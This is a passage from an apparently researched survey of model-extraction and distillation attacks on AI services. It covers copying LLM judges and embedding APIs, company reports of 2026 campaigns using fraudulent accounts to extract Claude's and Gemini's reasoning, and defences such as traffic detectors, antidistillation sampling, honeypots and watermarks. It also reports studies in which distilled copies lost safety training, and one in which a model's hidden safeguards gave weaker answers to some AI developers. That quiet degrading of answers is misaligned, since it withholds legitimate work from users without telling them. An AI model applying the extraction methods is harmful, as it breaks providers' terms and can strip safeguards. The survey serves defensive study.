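Training takes the order of the scores into account. The ordinary text loss treats every wrong score alike, so a student that predicts 8 for a 7 does no better than one that predicts 1. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the single correct score with a target that gives some probability to its neighbours:

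target = (1 − λ) · (all probability on the judge's score) + λ · (a bell curve centred on that score).

Training also adjusts λ, which controls the amount of smoothing. It starts with scores, moves on to comparisons and rankings, and ends with all three together so that the student doesn't lose its ability to score.

The table shows how often a copy made from Qwen3-1.7B agreed with each judge on one of the two data sets.

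| Judge | Exact score | Within one point | Same preference between two answers | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

The paper's abstract reports scoring accuracy of up to 73.3%, but that figure counts any score within one point as correct. The copy matched the exact score in 54.0% of cases. The 87.0% result for comparisons is more impressive because it is probably close to the limit. A copy trained on scores can hardly match a judge's direct comparisons more often than the judge's own scores do.

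Written reasoning helped here too. When GPT-5.4 explained its scores, the copy's agreement with it on comparisons rose from 78.3% to 88.6%. With a simpler attack that chose its questions at random, agreement rose from 42.3% to 87.5%, nearly eliminating the more elaborate method's advantage. The reasoning text may not account for all of the improvement, because GPT-5.4's judgments may also have become more predictable once it reasoned first.

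### Copying text-embedding services

Some APIs run an embedding model, which turns a passage into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, rather than returning text or token probabilities. Passages about similar things get similar vectors, so search engines use the vectors to find documents that match a query. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, for less than $300 each.

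They sent about 8.7 million queries and web passages from a public data set and trained versions of BERT to return the same vectors. If tᵢ is the service's vector for text i and sᵢ the student's, the loss is

L_embed = −(1/n) · Σᵢ (tᵢ · sᵢ) / (‖tᵢ‖ ‖sᵢ‖).

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the service returns (0.6, 0.8) and the student returns (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is −0.96. The lowest possible loss, −1, means the vectors point in the same direction. OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 numbers and the larger BERT model's have only 1,024, so the student needs one extra matrix to convert between the two sizes.

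The scores below measure how well each system places relevant documents among its first ten results, out of 100.

| Service | Test material | Original | Copy handles everything | Copy handles only the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Similar to training | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Cohere | Other subjects | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI | Similar to training | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI | Other subjects | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 |

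The last column covers the case where someone already has documents with vectors from the service and wants to search them without paying for each query. For Cohere, searching with the copy works almost as well as searching with the original.

Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it also started from BERT. Cohere had published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it was the type that BERT uses. The model's limits on text length and vector size also fitted BERT. They recommend that companies start from a model that outsiders can't guess. Cohere had also published its vectors for the data set used in the attack, so an attacker could have got much of the training data for free.

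Someone who only wants good search may not need to copy anything. Tamber and colleagues cite a model the size of the smaller BERT, trained in the ordinary way, that scored 55.1 on a related benchmark. The two commercial services scored 55.4 and 55.0. Copying is more useful to someone who wants vectors compatible with the service's, or who wants to study how to raise their own pages in its search results. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) treats copying of this kind as the main threat to embedding services.

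### How many answers a copy needs

Several of these experiments varied the amount of data while keeping the rest fixed:

| What was copied | Small data set | Medium | Large | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-or-negative classifier, Wikipedia text | 6,735 queries: 89.6% | 67,349: 91.4% | 673,490: 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Answer finder, random words | 8,760 queries: 60.6 | 87,599: 79.1 | 875,990: 85.8 | 90.6 |
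| Cohere embeddings, smaller BERT | 100,000 texts: 67.5 | 400,000: 69.8 | 8.7 million: 71.4 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI embeddings, smaller BERT | 100,000 texts: 59.4 | 400,000: 64.9 | 8.7 million: 68.6 | 71.7 |

The first examples bring most of the gain. For the classifier, using ten times as many queries added 1.8 points, and another tenfold increase added nothing. The starting model can matter more than the amount of data. For example, 100,000 texts produced a better copy of Cohere's service than 400,000 texts produced of OpenAI's.

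Copying the judge took very few queries. With a budget of 0.5% of the candidate questions, the copy of GPT-5.4 came within one point of its score about half the time and agreed with more than 70% of its comparisons. That budget amounts to 270 scores if the pool held 18,000 questions with three answers each, as the paper's description suggests. Choosing the questions carefully helped only modestly. On one data set, the copy came within one point 59.1% of the time with careful selection and 57.2% with random questions.

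No single limit on the number of examples therefore protects a model from copying. Two thousand solutions were enough for Nie and colleagues because the student already had nearly everything the teacher had, while 150 million tokens of conversation did not improve LLaMA's factual knowledge. Limiting queries can make broad copying harder, but a limit low enough to protect a narrow skill would also get in the way of ordinary customers.

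### Safety training and other traits

Copies don't reliably inherit a teacher's refusals. Gudibande and colleagues' copies became less toxic as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did, but later studies mostly found the opposite.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, and they became more likely to give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. The teacher gave harmful answers to 3.1% of such prompts, and the paper suggests that distillation magnified this small weakness. Another possible reason is that the students were trained only on the refusals, without the reasoning that led to them.

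Harmless training data can also weaken a student model's safeguards. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became more useful after distillation on harmless tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The fixed wording placed around each training prompt increased this effect. All the experiments used LoRA, so the size of the effect under full training is unknown.

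*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports the most striking figures, but from a weaker test. It describes copying Meditron-7B, a medical model, into the open model LLaMA-3 8B. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the copy gave 43 unsafe answers, compared with 33 for Meditron and 23 for LLaMA-3 before this training. Meditron had little safety to pass on, so these results don't establish the paper's conclusion that safety doesn't transfer. The copy may have learned Meditron's willingness to answer.

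*DART* (2026) describes a clearer split between skill and restraint, in which the student model learned to reason about when questions about demographic groups call for different treatment but did not learn the limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. One explanation is that the teacher writes out its reasoning, while many of its limits show only in what it leaves out.

A student can also keep behaviour from its own base model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained on teachers' reasoning about safety still gave some unsafe answers, and traced some of these to the students' base models. Generating several answers and filtering out those that resembled the base model's behaviour made the students safer, with little loss of usefulness.

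Traits can also pass to a student model without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers altered a teacher's behaviour and trained a student on data unrelated to the alteration. The student still picked up the altered trait. An attacker who selects only answers about one skill may therefore also copy traits that no one can see in the data.

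## Copying campaigns reported by AI companies

The researchers in the experiments above had both the original model and the copy, so they could measure how much ability had passed from one to the other. A company whose customers are copying its model sees only their requests. It can count the requests and try to trace who sent them, but it can't see the new model being trained. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published accounts of copying campaigns since February 2026. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

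### The first accounts, February 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a letter to the US House committee that studies competition with China. According to Just Security, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. FDD's policy brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged this had continued over the past year. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI warned that copied models often lose the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in biology or chemistry easier.

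Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own account on the same day. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally replaces with a summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google thought the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

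Google blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts without naming any. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Mahmood said all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. But in the report he cited, Google didn't say which country the attempts came from.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese laboratories. They had exchanged over 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

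| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, image recognition |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks |

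MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, the company at the centre of OpenAI's complaint, accounted for less than 1%.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. To find out who was behind the requests, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to them. It traced some of this data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched some to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

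Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Seven laboratories by September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days in its period, using all 92 days for May to July.

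| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The two disclosures also don't show how fast copying grew, because the February figures have no dates and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

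Anthropic called the Alibaba campaign the largest it had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic says Alibaba used this material to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Someone who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model would get an answer written by Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi sent Claude conversations that users had already had with its own model, MiMo. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free partly to collect these conversations, since most of the copying began as the free period was ending.

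The customer requests, relayed to another company on a different continent, contained company code, working passwords and personal data. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying, and thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware of it.

The remaining two laboratories are SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a company, with no visible link to itself, that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to Chinese ones. Anthropic concludes that the company's purpose is to collect its customers' exchanges with the models. In May, another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from Google (2026) had described a wider trade in which professional intermediaries sell anonymous access to premium models.

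### Why copiers want the reasoning

The campaigns tried hard to get Claude's written-out reasoning. Anthropic calls transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

Suppose a student model is trained on the question "17 × 24" with only the answer, 408. The text loss from the last section then covers only that number, so the student must learn to produce it without intermediate steps. If the teacher also writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", the student has a target at every step. Each step is easy to learn, and the same steps work for 17 × 26. This is consistent with the experiment in which worked solutions passed on 96% of a teacher's gain in mathematics.

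Companies therefore avoid giving customers the raw reasoning. They may return a summary, which leaves out many of the steps, or an encrypted copy that the customer's software sends back with the next message so the model can continue its reasoning.

Copiers also used Claude to score their models' answers. In reinforcement learning, the student model writes several answers to a question, Claude scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The student learns from its own answers, and Claude contributes only the scores. Anthropic reported such grading by DeepSeek in February and by Zhipu and Xiaomi in September. Zhipu also had Claude write tasks and filter training data.

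Anthropic argues that reasoning carries over from one subject to another. In its research, a model distilled from a leading model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the training data contained little about either. Anthropic also found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can bring large gains. Its September report gives no figures for either finding, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effects. The company says Claude's safeguards don't pass to the copy, which is consistent with most but not all of the experiments in the last section.

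### Anthropic's countermeasures

In October Anthropic described three kinds of defence. The first restricts where a model's hidden reasoning can be used. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, explains that the API now accepts encrypted reasoning only together with the conversation that produced it. This rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse among new accounts. On several of the newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it.

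The second defence is a classifier that examines requests in two stages and blocks those that look like attempts to extract reasoning. The third makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Anthropic bans accounts or limits their use, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests. It may also ask customers it suspects to prove their identity.

Anthropic announced the results of the safeguards on 12 October. Copiers were getting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and the safeguards blocked less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

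These results come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new methods, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. The range is also wide. If the Alibaba campaign had shrunk in the same proportion, it would still have collected between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges. The experiment in mathematics needed only 2,000 worked solutions, although its student already had most of the teacher's ability. A reduction of this size would probably hinder copying a broad range of skills much more than copying a single one.

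Some of the copying may also have moved to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff then turned to the leading model of another US company and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, the staff chose these two models because they considered the safeguards weaker. A fall in copying at one company can therefore mean a rise at another. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

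Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can affect many customers. If one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning and the classifier catches every attempt, it would correctly block 1,000 out of a million requests and could wrongly block up to 999. Up to about half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers, who may also have to pay for them. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten the conversation.

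Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Anthropic has misjudged this balance at least once. In June it apologised for hidden safeguards in Fable 5 that gave weaker answers to some people working on AI development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic also lost revenue from the October defences, which it says turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

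### How reliable the figures are

Nearly all the numbers come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic also has a political interest. It has long supported US limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in a February post that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress is not evidence against those limits, because copying explains much of it. These interests do not make the figures wrong. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it has published only its conclusions and a few examples, not the request records an outsider would need to check them.

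It can be difficult to tell which company sent a request, even with the records. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access from the same resellers. Anthropic therefore can't assign all of an account's requests to one company and has to look at the requests themselves.

The number of Claude's answers that ended up in a training set may also be much lower than the number of exchanges. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot relayed requests partly to serve its customers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them Moonshot kept. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software.

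The counts also entirely omit campaigns that the companies did not notice. They omit the transcripts that SenseTime bought too, because those came from conversations that looked like ordinary use.

There is independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies automating the process, and specialists preparing the material for training smaller models. They also show that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The review supports the general reports of copying but not the specific numbers, and much of what it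 describes is open use of a standard technique rather than secret campaigns with fraudulent accounts.

### Replies from the accused

The accused companies have said little. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment in October.

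VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports statements from both OpenAI and Moonshot. OpenAI says it stopped an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Moonshot's denial is about the cause of K3's improvement. A company could collect another model's answers and still owe most of its progress to a better architecture.

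Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard method of AI development. Anthropic and Google agree that the method is legitimate. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and Google sells a service for doing so. Both companies object to copying without permission, which breaks their terms of service. Anthropic also objects to the use of false identities and stolen payment details.

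Critics call the companies' complaints hypocritical, because the same companies trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The companies can reply that reading a public web page doesn't require a fake account, but this is a weak answer to an author whose pirated book they used. The criticism isn't evidence about whether the campaigns took place, but it weakens the companies' claim that taking a model's outputs is theft, since they would have to explain why a model's text deserves more protection than the human writing it was trained on.

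### Government action up to December 2026

Distillation is not in itself illegal, as The Straits Times notes. Google says breaches of its terms may lead to legal action. The US government has mostly relied on warnings. In July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

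On 23 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against companies that secretly distil models on a large scale. He also mentioned the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which US companies may not export certain goods without a licence. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese model developer to the list because of distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

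The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that restricts the sale of AI chips to data centres outside the United States (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It took effect on 19 November and also covers some data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. Under guidance from 1 December, some of these data centres need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule doesn't mention copying as an offence, but it could limit copying indirectly, because a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

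### How much the copied answers contributed

Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Nobody outside the companies seems to have estimated how much. A proper estimate would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results. Only the laboratories that trained the models have the data to do this, and they have little reason to publish their findings.

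Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that copied answers matter most in post-training, which refines how a finished base model performs particular tasks. Blocking them would therefore mainly slow the updates between major releases. Limits on chips matter more in pretraining, which produces the base model and takes far more computing power. Reuters likewise concluded that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

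Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to tell what effect a copying campaign had. A US government centre judged it the most capable model for hacking among those whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic says Zhipu copied hacking skills from American models while developing it. Both statements may be true, but the centre did not assess where GLM-5.3's hacking skills came from.

If copied answers were essential to these laboratories, their new releases should slow down once the October countermeasures took hold. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and is late, but a source told Reuters that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The two restrictions arrived within weeks of each other, so a delay after November could be due to either one.

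## Tests of methods that detect or hinder copying

Academic researchers have tested ways to detect or hinder copying, usually with small student models and simulated customers. Some methods check requests for signs of copying, while others change the answers or plant material in them. Many of the tests included only copiers who were unaware of the defence, and a defence that works against them may fail against a copier who knows about it.

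### Detecting copying from traffic

A provider can rarely identify a copier from a single request. A question about the symptoms of anaemia could come from a patient, a student or a program collecting medical answers to train a model. But a program that sends thousands of such questions produces a different mix of requests than ordinary customers do, and the provider can measure that difference.

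Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used an embedding model to turn each request into a vector. They then compared windows of 1,500 requests with past requests from honest users. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 · (average similarity between the two).

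Suppose two requests have a similarity of 1 if both are medical or neither is, and 0 otherwise. If 10% of ordinary requests are medical, the average similarity within ordinary traffic is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. Within a window of only medical questions, the average is 1, and between that window and ordinary traffic it is 0.1. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.62, compared with 0 for a window of ordinary traffic. If the copier's questions make up only 5% of the window, MMD² falls to 0.05² × 1.62 ≈ 0.004, because it shrinks with the square of the copier's share.

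The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of honest traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of copying queries with normal ones:

| Copier's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector works much less well on small windows. On five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% copying when each window held 1,500 requests, but only 1.2% when each held 100. Older detectors also did badly on text. In its original form, PRADA, which was designed for attacks on image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers.

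Liu and colleagues used only one setting, the copying of a film-review classifier, to test copiers who knew about the detector. They chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method, but at shares of 10% or more it stayed at 100%. Disguising the queries also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A more determined copier might do better, as attackers often have against earlier detectors.

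The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When copiers had sent 5% of the reference requests, it flagged 62.7% of the windows of legitimate traffic. A company that has missed earlier copying campaigns could face this problem.

A detector harms honest customers only when it flags them. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 100 copying accounts, and its detector flags 0.1% of the honest accounts and 90% of the copying ones. That is about 1,000 honest accounts and 90 copying accounts, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one honest account in 11,000.

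The test's 0.3% false-alarm rate is also per window, not per account. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer who sent ten windows of requests would have about a 3% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it. In the example, a second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about one honest account and 81 guilty ones flagged. Detection prevents copying only if the provider acts before the copier has collected enough answers.

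### Making answers worse for training

Restricting logprobs and logit bias does little against a copier who trains on text, so some researchers change the text itself. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust the teacher's probabilities before drawing each token. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses another model, called the proxy, as a stand-in:

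1. The provider first calculates the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights would most increase its loss on a chosen task, such as school mathematics. Moving the weights a small distance ε in that direction gives a second, slightly worse proxy.
2. For each possible next token v, the provider calculates Δ(v) = (log p_worse(v) − log p_proxy(v)) / ε. If Δ(v) is positive, training on that token tends to make the proxy worse at the task.
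3. The provider then draws the next token from softmax(log p_teacher(v)/τ + λ·Δ(v)), where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

In the toy model, suppose τ is 1 and λ·Δ is 1 for B and 0 for the other tokens. B's probability then rises from 24.2% to 46.4%, which equals C's new probability. If λ·Δ were 1 for D instead of B, D's probability would rise only from 1.2% to 3.2%. As long as λ is small, the teacher therefore still rarely generates tokens that originally had very low probabilities.

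Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter proxy and student from different model families. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes answers less useful for training. Raising the temperature enough to make the student less accurate than it was before copying cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still got 70% of the problems right.

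These figures understate the loss to honest users. In one sample answer from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", declined to help with sales calculations, and then solved the problem correctly. This answer counts as correct in a test of accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should therefore also measure how fluent and usable the answers are.

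Savani and colleagues didn't test a copier who knew about the defence. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with copiers who adapted to the defence, and their students regained much or nearly all of the lost accuracy. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that low and moderate levels of the defence made almost no difference once the copier had trained the student further.

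Libon and colleagues point out that tests of related methods have also mostly assumed a passive copier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes one of these methods, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. On a test of general knowledge, the method reduced the student's accuracy to about 10%, roughly the same as random guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method meant to make spoiled answers harder for the copier to recognise.

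### Sharing randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers used to draw tokens. In the toy model, the system can draw a token by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing A if the number is below 0.089, B if between 0.089 and 0.331, C if between 0.331 and 0.988, and D otherwise.

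The provider sorts questions into groups by meaning. It then uses a secret key to calculate the random number from the question's group and how many questions the account has already asked in that group. If two accounts each ask their first question in a group, both get the same number. If that number is 0.5, for example, both get C. If one of them asks again in that group, it gets a new number.

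"Lossless" here means that each answer an account receives has the same probabilities as it would without the defence, and that the account's answers are independent of each other. A customer with one account therefore can't notice any difference, but a copier who spreads similar questions over many accounts gets many repeated answers. In the simplest case, where all accounts get the same sequence of answers, a student model learns no more from 50 accounts than from one. The theoretical limit on its error is then about seven times (√50) as high as with independent answers.

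The definition applies to each account separately, so two customers who ask for a company name could get the same suggestion. Diao and colleagues expect research groups that send similar questions from many accounts to get less varied answers, and recommend giving these groups another form of access.

In the main test, Qwen3.5-397B answered ten wordings of each problem, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. With the defence, wordings in the same group shared random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in grouping.

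| Test | Student | Before copying | Ordinary answers | With the defence | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

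The paper's text reports smaller gains on GSM8K with the defence, 11.2 and 35.1 points, but the scores in its results table give 19.1 and 36.4.

The students kept more than half of the gain in every case, so the defence hinders copying but doesn't prevent it. It would do little against a copier who needs only a few thousand answers, as in the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, because a single account could collect them. It also weakens when a copier's questions cover many subjects, since fewer of them fall into the same group. Diao and colleagues discuss copiers who adapt to the defence, but test only mistakes in grouping.

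### Luring copiers towards useless knowledge

Some copying programs base each new question on terms in the previous answer. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) designed a trap, or honeypot, for such programs. For each field, they collected true but useless topics, such as the ancient theory that imbalances between bodily fluids cause disease. They kept a topic only if training on it had almost no effect on a test model's score. The medical and financial traps each had 1,500 topics, with every topic linked to three others.

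When a session looks like copying, the provider adds a sentence to its answers that mentions a topic useless for training the student model. If the copying program asks about that topic, the answer leads to more such topics, and the program uses up its queries on them. In a medical test with 200 queries, the detector flagged the program after five queries, and over 90% of its later queries were about these topics.

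Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the original and Llama-3.1-8B as the copy. With 500 queries, the defence reduced the average agreement between them on medical, financial and legal questions from 44.0% to 37.8%. This is a drop of 6.2 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 14%, though the paper's abstract calls it a reduction of 6.2%.

The tests included copiers who knew about the trap and tried to counter it. One countermeasure, discarding answers that seemed irrelevant, also removed useful answers and increased the loss of agreement on medical questions from 8.2 to 15.8 points. The most effective countermeasure reduced the loss to 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the trap may have had no effect in that case. The trap also did very little against programs that work through a fixed list of questions.

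None of 8,242 harmless questions triggered the trap, but they came from standard tests, not real customers. The detector's suspicion scores rise as a session goes on, so heavy users are more likely to trigger the trap. In a separate check of heavy users, 95% of the scores were no higher than 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6. An honest customer whose score crossed it would get answers containing remarks about obsolete medicine or similar subjects.

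### Watermarks that pass to the copy

A watermark can help to prove copying afterwards, but it doesn't prevent it. In a simple version, a secret key selects half of the vocabulary at each position in the text, and the provider makes those tokens slightly more likely. A student model trained on the answers can pick up the same preference. For example, the key might select 5,200 of the 10,000 tokens the student writes, instead of the expected 5,000. If the tokens were independent, an excess that large would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 times.

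*TextSeal* (2026) uses a more direct test, which requires access to the suspected student. The tester runs the student on the teacher's watermarked answers and checks whether its top predictions at each position tend to be tokens that the watermark key promotes. The students gained 10 to 15% on GSM8K whether or not the teacher's answers were watermarked. *Watermark Basins* (2026) likewise found that students trained on watermarked answers did about as well as one trained on unwatermarked answers.

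A student model can inherit a watermark from a teacher it doesn't closely resemble. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a watermark passed from Llama 2 7B to Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model with a different tokenizer. Diao and colleagues cite a study in which a watermark was detectable in a student even when only a small part of its training text was watermarked. They also note that most watermarks change the probabilities of the answers, so honest users don't get exactly the original model.

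Copiers may try to remove the watermark, and *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) includes such copiers in its tests. According to *MarkTune* (2025), copiers without the secret key can't directly check whether the watermark is gone. But the same paper says that making a watermark that survives all further training is an open problem.

Even a clear result shows only that a student learned from the teacher's text, not how its developer got that text. The developer may have collected answers that customers published on the web, or bought answers from data vendors, as SenseTime did. A company would still need evidence from its account records to show that a developer ran a copying campaign.

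## What the user's device learns when it runs the first or last layers

The methods in the last section assume that the company runs the whole model and sends out only answers. In a split model, part of the model runs on a device the user controls. Most research on split models is about what the server can learn about the user, so the argument that splitting endangers the company's weights is based largely on how the designs work and has had little direct testing.

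### The first layers on the device

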